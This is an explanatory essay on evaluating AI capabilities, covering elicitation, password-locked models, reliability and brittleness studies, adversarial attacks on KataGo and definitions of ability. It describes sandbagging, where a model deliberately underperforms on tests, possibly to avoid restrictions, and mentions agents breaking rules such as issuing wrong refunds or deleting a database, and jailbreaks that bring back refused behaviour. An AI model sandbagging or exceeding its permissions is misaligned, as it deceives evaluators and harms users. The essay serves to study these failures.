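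The long cyber exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, though AISI later estimated about 20. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Across the study's two exercises, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best run in that study reached step 22. McFadyen and colleagues report that, within a few months, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both exercises from start to finish. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

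These results may not carry over to other work. Agents gain most where they can check what they have done, and success on a cyber task is usually obvious. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million on its software tasks, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

### Fine-tuning and models with hidden abilities

Unlike the methods so far, fine-tuning changes the model itself, in one of two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model to reproduce correct answers, known as demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader marks them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely.

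To test how well an elicitation method works, an evaluator needs a model whose true ability is known. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

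Supervised fine-tuning worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When a locked model was trained on a weaker model's demonstrations, it outperformed that model but often fell well short of its own hidden ability, however many examples it was given. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that is better than every available human expert. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code. It did worse in mathematics when the locked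 model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues also studied elicitation with password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Both projects were partly motivated by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A developer might train a model to sandbag, or a model might do so of its own accord to avoid restrictions. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability during an evaluation from holding back effort on work that matters for safety, such as reviewing code for security flaws. In both cases, an evaluator who assumes that a low score reflects the model's full ability will underestimate the model.

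Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes use a multiple-choice test. Someone who knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so a score far below that suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular positions in the list of options rather than avoid the correct answers, so the method doesn't readily catch them.

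In a harder test, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five versions of an open model, some with password-locked abilities and the others with harmless but suspicious habits such as switching languages. A second team had to identify which ones were underperforming. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it was also allowed to train the models, it had classified two of the five correctly.

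Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. One correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging had little effect, which fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training on subjects outside the lock did little to remove it.

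Both studies may make fine-tuning look more effective than it is, because the researchers had put the locks in by fine-tuning, and such locks may be easy to remove with more of it. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried very small models that had learned the lock from the start of training, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Neither study tested a capable model that was sandbagging for reasons of its own, which might resist fine-tuning more strongly.

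### Teaching or revealing?

Fine-tuning might teach a model something new, in which case the higher score is weak evidence of what the model could do before. This seems unlikely with a handful of examples. One solved problem can't teach all of programming, so a model that writes good code after seeing it must already have known how. With thousands of examples, the model may have learned the skill or already had it, and the score would rise in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing the two.

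Prompts raise a smaller version of the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning. Some think it only reveals abilities the model already has, because it can reward only answers the model already produces. They also cite cases where the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both had a great many attempts at each problem. On this view, the original could already solve the problems occasionally, and training made it succeed more often on some and less often on others.

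*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving old ones. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem only 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time (0.7^5). Wang and colleagues tested this by inventing four systems of algebra and training models only on single operations. The models got better at problems with two to five operations, which they had not seen in training, and their success rates on these problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the separate steps.

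The experiment supports the explanation, but whether the result counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts a model is allowed. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. At a success rate of 0.24%, a model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a correct answer would say that the untrained model could already solve the problem.

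For a safety evaluator, whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters less than who can do the fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads or steals a model can fine-tune it, so an ability that appears after a little fine-tuning is a risk either way. Users who can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers cannot use an ability that takes thousands of training examples to bring out.

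### Help that users may not have

Correctness feedback is another kind of help that may not be available outside a test. It mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It made less difference on other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, feedback explained almost none of the gain from a larger budget, which was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without.

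Even without feedback, the scoring helped the models. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, although the model did not know which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. Longer and parallel runs still raised scores under all three scoring methods. In a small pilot, using a model to select the answer recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

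Whether it is fair to give a model feedback during a test depends on the situation the test represents. Feedback is realistic for software and cyber tasks, where success is usually easy to see, but a patient who asks a medical question has no such way to check the answer.

Critics can also object that a high score partly measures the evaluator's skill, since a specialist who spends a week adjusting a prompt for one task puts some of their own knowledge into the result. This objection is weak for the budget results, because McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple scaffold on all five main benchmarks, with almost no changes for each one. AISI notes that the gains in its long cyber exercises required no particular technical skill from the operator, so anyone with enough money could get them.

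The objection is stronger when the scaffold is made for the task. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) automates this by having a strong model write a scaffold for a weaker one, test it on practice questions, study the mistakes and revise it before a hidden final test. If this works well, an attacker who lacks the skill to build a scaffold could pay to use a model that has it. But the score would then reflect both models, so crediting it all to the weaker one would overstate what that model can do alone.

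### Is the elicitation gap shrinking?

Evaluators probably have less to add now than they once did, because developers use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length, use tools and check their work, all of which used to require special prompts and scaffolds. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, summarises METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation made much more difference than the model version. But the agents that METR (2024) compared differed in their training as well as their scaffolds. The GPT-4 series began with the raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so part of the gain came from training that developers now do before release. In 2026, METR found no clear benefit from replacing its simple scaffolds with the leading commercial ones.

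Some of McFadyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models also gained less from resubmission, because they more often got the answer right the first time. These trends are suggestive at best, because they come from only six models.

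AISI argues that the gap between what models can do on a small fixed token budget and on a large one is widening. Its evidence is strongest for cyber tasks, where each generation of models gained more from every tenfold increase in tokens than the one before. The pattern is weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and there is little sign of it on the other three benchmarks. So the two sides are mostly measuring different things. Clever prompts and scaffolds probably add less than they did, while extra compute adds more on tasks where a model can check its own progress.

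The plain test also keeps changing. FrontierMath allowed about 10,000 tokens per problem in 2024, and by late 2025 the research group Epoch AI was allowing a million. Each such increase makes some of what used to count as elicitation part of the default test, so the measured gap shrinks even if the model is the same.

Much less is known about tasks that are hard to grade. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the answers, so models may have more unused ability in open-ended work than in coding or mathematics. A larger budget alone may not bring out that ability, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' research experiment didn't use all of theirs.

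## How are failures searched for, and what has the search found?

Kirgis and colleagues' research agents settled for less without being provoked, but many other failures appear only when testers look for them. A tester usually starts with a task the model can do, changes something that should make no difference, and checks whether the model still succeeds.

### Rewording, templates and altered puzzles

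The easiest way to search for failures is to change the wording of a task. In the Princeton reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. A question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a lower-case fragment ending in "latest census pls".

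The model may now fail only because the new version left out something it needed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked for this. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three people also judged the riskiest kinds, such as deleting small words. The new version kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

A template produces many more variants. The tester writes a question with blanks, fills them with different names, numbers or objects, and has a program work out each correct answer, so remembering a published question doesn't help the model much. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) used templates in *On the Brittleness of LLMs* to ask models whether an item is in a list of three or four. They varied the wording, the punctuation and the order of the items, and wrote some of the questions as a few lines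 of Python. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "East" is not among Hearts, Clubs and Spades, but got it wrong when Spades was listed before Clubs.

Another kind of test alters a familiar puzzle so that the right answer changes. In one classic psychology test, the subject learns that a closed container has a misleading label, and has to predict what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. A tester can make the container transparent, so that the other person can see the contents. A model that still gives the textbook answer, that the person will believe the label, has probably matched the story to one it has seen many times. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that small changes to such tests caused drastic drops in performance. Later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard versions,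 but small changes to the tests can still make them fail.

### Broken tools and repeated runs

Because agents depend on their tools, testers also make the tools fail on purpose, a method engineers call fault injection. The test software sometimes returns a timeout or a server error instead of the real result. The agent should then try again or find another source, but a bad one may treat the error as proof that there is nothing to find, or make up the missing result. Testers can also leave the tools working but change the format of their output, for example by reordering the fields in a flight record or writing the dates differently.

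The simplest way to search for failures is to run the same task again. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, which the company Sierra created in 2024, included repeated runs in its original design. Agents based on models such as GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks, and only about a quarter when they had to succeed in all eight of eight attempts (pass^8).

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues combined all of these methods except templates and altered puzzles. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), and the newest were GPT-5.5 (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026).

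They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

Each model attempted every task five times in its original form, then attempted the five reworded versions. In further runs, the team injected tool faults with 20% probability, or changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the logs for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, and graded how serious each was.

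The team used these runs to calculate twelve scores in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. "Safety" here means only how often and how badly an agent breaks the rules while doing ordinary work.

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of the five runs in which the model succeeds, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²,

and the model's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A model whose every run was a coin toss would average 0.2, because five tosses sometimes agree by chance.

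The preprint understated consistency because its faulty formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, explains the correction and describes how the team blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, one of them through copies posted online.

### What improved

The least accurate model succeeded on 17% of tasks and the most accurate on 80%, averaged over both benchmarks. Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The team left safety out of this average because rare but severe harm would barely affect it.

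Rabanser and colleagues call the gains in reliability small, but the two scales are hard to compare. A rise from 0.69 to 0.87 closes more than half the gap to a perfect score. The separate scores are more informative, and some improved a great deal. The table shows three models on τ-bench, with figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

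| Score on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Tool faults did little harm to most models, old or new. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the team injected faults. The faults were fairly simple, though, and the team did not test larger disruptions such as a new version of a tool's interface.

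Rule-breaking fell sharply, from nearly two thirds of the airline tasks for Claude 3 Haiku to about 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity was 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. That average comes from only a handful of cases, because there were just 26 tasks.

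Calibration also improved. A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Most models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench, though Claude models were better calibrated than most. Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user find the failures. Discrimination measures how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and, in some recent models, got worse.

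### What did not improve

GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the GAIA questions correctly, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, but its outcome consistency was only 0.60. With five runs per question, a score of 0.60 means the model was right on some runs and wrong on others for 42% to 63% of the questions, depending on how the runs split. The best models scored 0.84, which means mixed results on 17% to 25% of the questions.

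The agents also worked differently from run to run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

Some of the apparent lack of progress comes from the formula, which counts steady failure as consistency. On GAIA, the least accurate model (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both scored 0.84 on outcome consistency. All eight models with accuracy between 30% and 63% scored lower, between 0.58 and 0.76. A model that improves from failing almost everything to succeeding half the time will therefore usually score lower on consistency, although no user would prefer the old version. Small differences in the score also mean little on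 τ-bench. One failed run on one otherwise perfect task lowers the score by about 0.025, and GPT-5.5 scored only 0.03 higher than GPT-5.2.

Rewording the tasks lowered accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The robustness score is a model's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77, which implies that its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%.

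It seems odd that an agent can cope with a failed server but not with a few typos. Rabanser and colleagues think the type of task matters. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, but on GAIA a slight misreading can send the agent on a completely different web search. Some rewordings may also have blurred a detail the agent needed to find the exact answer, which is the only one GAIA accepts.

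### Would a more capable model be reliable anyway?

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and another language model judged the rule-breaking. The models ran at zero temperature, so they may be less consistent in ordinary use than these scores suggest. The choice of measures is partly a matter of judgement. For example, few people want a brainstorming tool to produce the same ideas every time. The team argues in hindsight that its tests could have given early warning of incidents such as the Replit database deletion, but it did not test the products involved.

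Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability needs separate study, despite the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. A company can fix failures that always occur on the same tasks, or give those tasks to a person, but it can't plan for failures that occur on different tasks each time.

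This is a good reason to measure reliability in today's models. It is less convincing as a prediction, because a company's tasks, such as handling refund requests, don't get harder when a new benchmark comes out. On a fixed set of tasks, rising accuracy eventually forces consistency up. With many runs per task, the lowest possible outcome consistency is 0.04 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.81 for one with 95% accuracy. However, high accuracy on one wording of a task doesn't guarantee high accuracy on other wordings, and it doesn't help anyone spot the 5% of runs that still fail.

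### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues used simpler tasks than the Princeton team but tried many more kinds of rewording. They took eight well-known benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, and changed the questions in four ways. They damaged words with typos and stray spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrased the wording. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download.

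The table gives results for five of the eight models on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by any one change in that category.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
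| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, appears to come from adding padding around the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model. Padding barely affected the two commercial models. Damaged words reduced their performance about as much as that of the open models, so greater size and better training had not solved that problem.

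These are worst cases, and a typical change did less harm. Ordinary typos lowered Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about two points. Three of the most harmful word-level changes lowered it by 2.8 points on average, or 2.4 when the model could reason step by step before answering. Combined changes could do far more damage, and Qwen3 8B, a small model, lost up to 45% on MMLU when the team applied two in a row.

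Small losses can still affect which model looks best. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A gap of one or two points is probably too small to be a basis for choosing between models.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from rewording questions rather than from some questions being harder than others. If a model correctly answers a fraction q of a question's versions, rewording contributes a variance of q(1 − q) for that question. They average this over all questions and divide by the total variance, a(1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy. Rewording accounts for around half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

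This share can rise as a model improves, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose one model correctly answers 95% of the versions of every question. All of its variation comes from rewording, so its share is 100%. Another model always gets 50% of the questions right, always gets 30% wrong, and gets the other 20% right in half of their versions. Its share is only 21%, although it is wrong eight times as often and rewording causes slightly more variation in absolute terms.

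Part of the measured effect is probably random variation. The team ran each version of each question only once, so it could not separate the effect of the wording from chance, and it calls the share it attributes to rewording an upper bound. It also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably makes the model look more brittle than it is when it reasons for longer.

### Searching for the worst case

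In an adversarial search, the tester uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one. A person can do this by hand, or a program can do it millions of times. One of the clearest results comes from the board game Go, where the open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the training reinforced moves that led to wins. It could also query the copy to predict KataGo's replies.

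The first published attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early under the scoring rules that computers use. Go players objected that KataGo would have won under the usual human rules. The team then found a second attack that does not depend on a technicality. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

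The attacking program wins by exploiting a weakness in its opponent, not by playing good Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. Thousands of games against ordinary opponents might never have revealed the weakness, because such opponents rarely create the positions that expose it. The rule of three would then have given a very low failure rate, which would have been correct for games against ordinary opponents.

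KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Go should be fairly easy to defend, since the game is narrow and KataGo's normal play is so strong. But the attackers could practise against a copy of the program as much as they liked, which people attacking a commercial language model usually can't do.

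Testers attack a model's safeguards in much the same way. A person, or a second model acting as the attacker, sends a request that the safeguards should block, studies the response and revises the request. Testers report the share of requests that eventually get through. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker made at each request and what counted as getting through. It also can't be compared with the Princeton scores, which leave out deliberate attacks.

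### Problems with lists of failures

Song and colleagues sort the failures in their survey by type of reasoning and by type of failure. They separate reasoning about physical action from other reasoning, which they divide into informal (everyday and social judgement) and formal (logic, mathematics and code). Their types of failure are "fundamental" ones that stem from how language models work and affect many tasks, limitations in particular fields, and robustness problems, where a small change makes a model fail at something it had done well.

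The informal failures include many that psychologists have also found in people. For example, models give too much weight to whatever comes first, and they answer differently when a tester rewords the same choice. They also have much more trouble than humans using updated information when an older version appears earlier in the text.

The survey is useful for deciding what to test, but it can't show how common these failures are. Song and colleagues explain that research in this area typically begins with a simple test that reveals a glaring failure, and larger studies then check how general it is. Researchers rarely write a paper about a simple test that the model passed, so the starting examples are selected for failure. Song and colleagues blame the design and training of language models for several weaknesses, but test results alone can't show that a weakness labeled "fundamental" is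 permanent. They report that GPT-3 largely failed tests about other people's beliefs, and that later language models can solve many of them.

A long list of failures can also hide a low failure rate. Hergert and colleagues call performance on their list-membership questions "consistently brittle", but the seven models answered 98.6% of them correctly on average. The errors number in the hundreds of thousands only because the team asked more than 60 million questions. More than half of the errors came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, while the best, Qwen2.5 32B, was right 99.9% of the time. The models also had to answer in a single word, so they could not write out any reasoning.

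Hergert and colleagues reasonably reply that a system that understands lists should make no mistakes on a question this easy. They also found that the order of the items changed the answer to a few percent of the questions, a much larger share than the overall error rate. But four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and a single wrong answer among them makes the question count as inconsistent.

Failure rates can also be based on too few cases. Parupudi (2025), in *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model solve 1,000 school mathematics problems step by step and grouped the sentences in its solutions by meaning. If the final answer was wrong, every sentence in the solution counted as a failure. The most striking result was a score of 0% on "calculating combinations with restrictions", which Parupudi presents as a systematic failure, but that group contained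 only 11 sentences. They were about choosing toppings, so they may all come from one or two problems. If so, a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

The model in that study was a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023, nearly two years old when the paper appeared in October 2025. Even the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* covers only models from 2025 and earlier, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer ones by April 2026. An old failure can still be worth knowing about, but somebody has to repeat the test on current models before citing it as evidence about them. Parupudi planned to repeat the analysis on "state-of-the-art" models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, but their developers had already replaced all three.

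## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

Hergert and colleagues argue that a system which understands lists should never get an easy question about them wrong. They assume that one clear failure is enough to show that a system lacks an ability. Evaluators who do elicitation work assume nearly the opposite, that a model has an ability if they can find fair conditions in which it succeeds. Psychologists and philosophers argued about what it takes to have an ability long before language models existed, mostly with people, infants and animals in mind, and some of them have now applied their answers to AI.

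### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what a system knows (competence) from what it does on a given occasion (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with native English speakers' mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim", and someone who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin does lack the knowledge.

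A failure can hide an ability. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. Psychologists tested whether babies know this with puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

Success on a test can also be misleading. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been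 watching people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

In one study, Mitchell's group found that accuracy alone would overestimate AI models' reasoning on puzzles presented as text and underestimate it on puzzles presented as images. The models had to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another, apply it to a new grid and state the rule in words. When models solved text puzzles correctly, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. With image puzzles, models sometimes stated the right rule but got the answer wrong because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

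In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that AI researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to explain away successes. Teachers know that a student can pass by cheating, or know the material and fail because of nerves, but researchers seldom consider that a language model might also fail at something it can do. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They leave knowledge out of the definition because people disagree about whether a model knows anything.

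### Able if it would succeed when it tried

That leaves the question of which conditions are ideal. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) answer it by starting with a very simple test and correcting its flaws. Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Before testing Kevin, somebody has to decide which vases to use and what counts as a right answer. If the vases come from another dynasty, his score may be weak evidence of his ability with Ming vases. He also has to succeed reliably across a range of vases, because he could get a single one right by guessing. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary program that picks every token at random. It could produce any answer that a language model gives, so if one success were enough, this program would count as able to do almost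 everything.

Kevin might also fail because the room is dark, so the definition has to allow for suitable conditions. With these changes, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most AI practitioners already use this definition and that it is still too generous. Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or he might be picking out the most worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, a model prompted to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer "What is 23 + 34?" without doing any addition.

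To rule out such coincidences, they borrow an old idea from the philosophy of action, that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Their definition is roughly this:

A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across problems whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was trying to do X.

Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test for "trying", which doesn't require a will or an intention. The model's output must change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and it must stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer if the tester replaces 23 with 24, but it should still answer 57 if the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part. A model instructed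 to output a random number between 50 and 60 might say 57 once, but it fails the second part.

Wrong answers can still be evidence that a model is trying to do a task. If a model answers 58 however the tester words 23 + 34, and answers 59 for 24 + 34, it is probably trying to add and getting it wrong.

To evaluate a model, the tester first chooses a test for whether the model is trying to do the task. The tester then runs many problems under several sets of conditions, discards every output that fails this test, and checks whether the rest succeed. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably on the remaining outputs under any one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin give no number for "reliably" because the right threshold depends on the ability. For producing hate speech, for example, a single case might be enough to cause concern.

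Testing behaviour doesn't always work. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so the tester can't vary the input while keeping the task the same. Behaviour also can't distinguish between two abilities that would always produce the same outputs. In such cases, researchers may have to examine what happens inside the model.

### What counts as the model

Whether a model can do something also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network that scores possible next tokens. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the software that splits text into tokens, the temperature setting, the prompt, the developer's hidden instructions and any content filters. They admit that this is largely a convention. In their view, anything that stays fixed in every evaluation of a model can reasonably count as part of it, and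 a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model.

Suppose a developer puts a perfect filter around a model that can write malware. The model lacks what Harding and Sharadin call the "deployment-specific" ability, because no user of the product can get malware out of it. It still has the general ability, so a thief who copied the network without the filter could get malware out of it.

They consider a fine-tuned model to be a different model, so they don't treat its success as direct evidence about the original. They accept it as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training.

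Training a model to refuse makes it much less likely to attempt a task, but usually doesn't affect how well it does the task when it makes an attempt. This is why a jailbreak can bring the behaviour back. Red teams that attack a safeguard are therefore mainly testing whether the model will attempt the task.

A model that always refused would be a problem for the definition. If no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech, most people would say that its training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin address this with a requirement from the philosophical literature that some action leading to the result be open to the model. They measure how open an action is by the probability that the model produces it. In practice, evaluators can rarely show that this probability is close to zero for every possible prompt.

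The definition also changes what counts as a fair comparison. The same prompt and scaffold may hold one model back more than another, so Harding and Sharadin would find the best conditions for each model. They would exclude cheats, such as a prompt that contains the answer, by testing whether the model is trying. The developers of HELM, a large benchmark, deliberately used the same prompts for every model, partly because they saw prompting as something users do. Harding and Sharadin reply that what users can do with a model is a separate question from what the model can do.

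In METR's preliminary results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each did better with a different scaffold, so comparing them on the same scaffold can be unfair to one of them. Searching for each model's best conditions can also be unfair if the evaluator spends a week on one model and an hour on the other.

### Two halves of one definition

Elicitation focuses on the "if it tried" half of Harding and Sharadin's definition. In many of the failures METR calls spurious, such as refusals, the model was not really trying. Failure-finding focuses on "reliably", which the Princeton team tested by repeating and rewording tasks.

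The definition is closer to the elicitation side, though, because it requires reliability in only one set of conditions. If a model always succeeds at a task with one prompt and fails with every other, an evaluator could say it has the ability, but a user who didn't know the right prompt would find the model useless for that task.

The test for trying can also remove the failures that brittleness researchers look for. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 sums, each in several wordings. On 60 of them the model gives the same answer every time, and 57 of those answers are right. On the other 40, its answer depends on the wording. The model's success rate is 95% if the tester discards those 40 because the model wasn't trying to add, but 57% if they count as failures. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems. When the model's behaviour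 in practice matters, they suggest also reporting how often it tries, which in this example is 60%.

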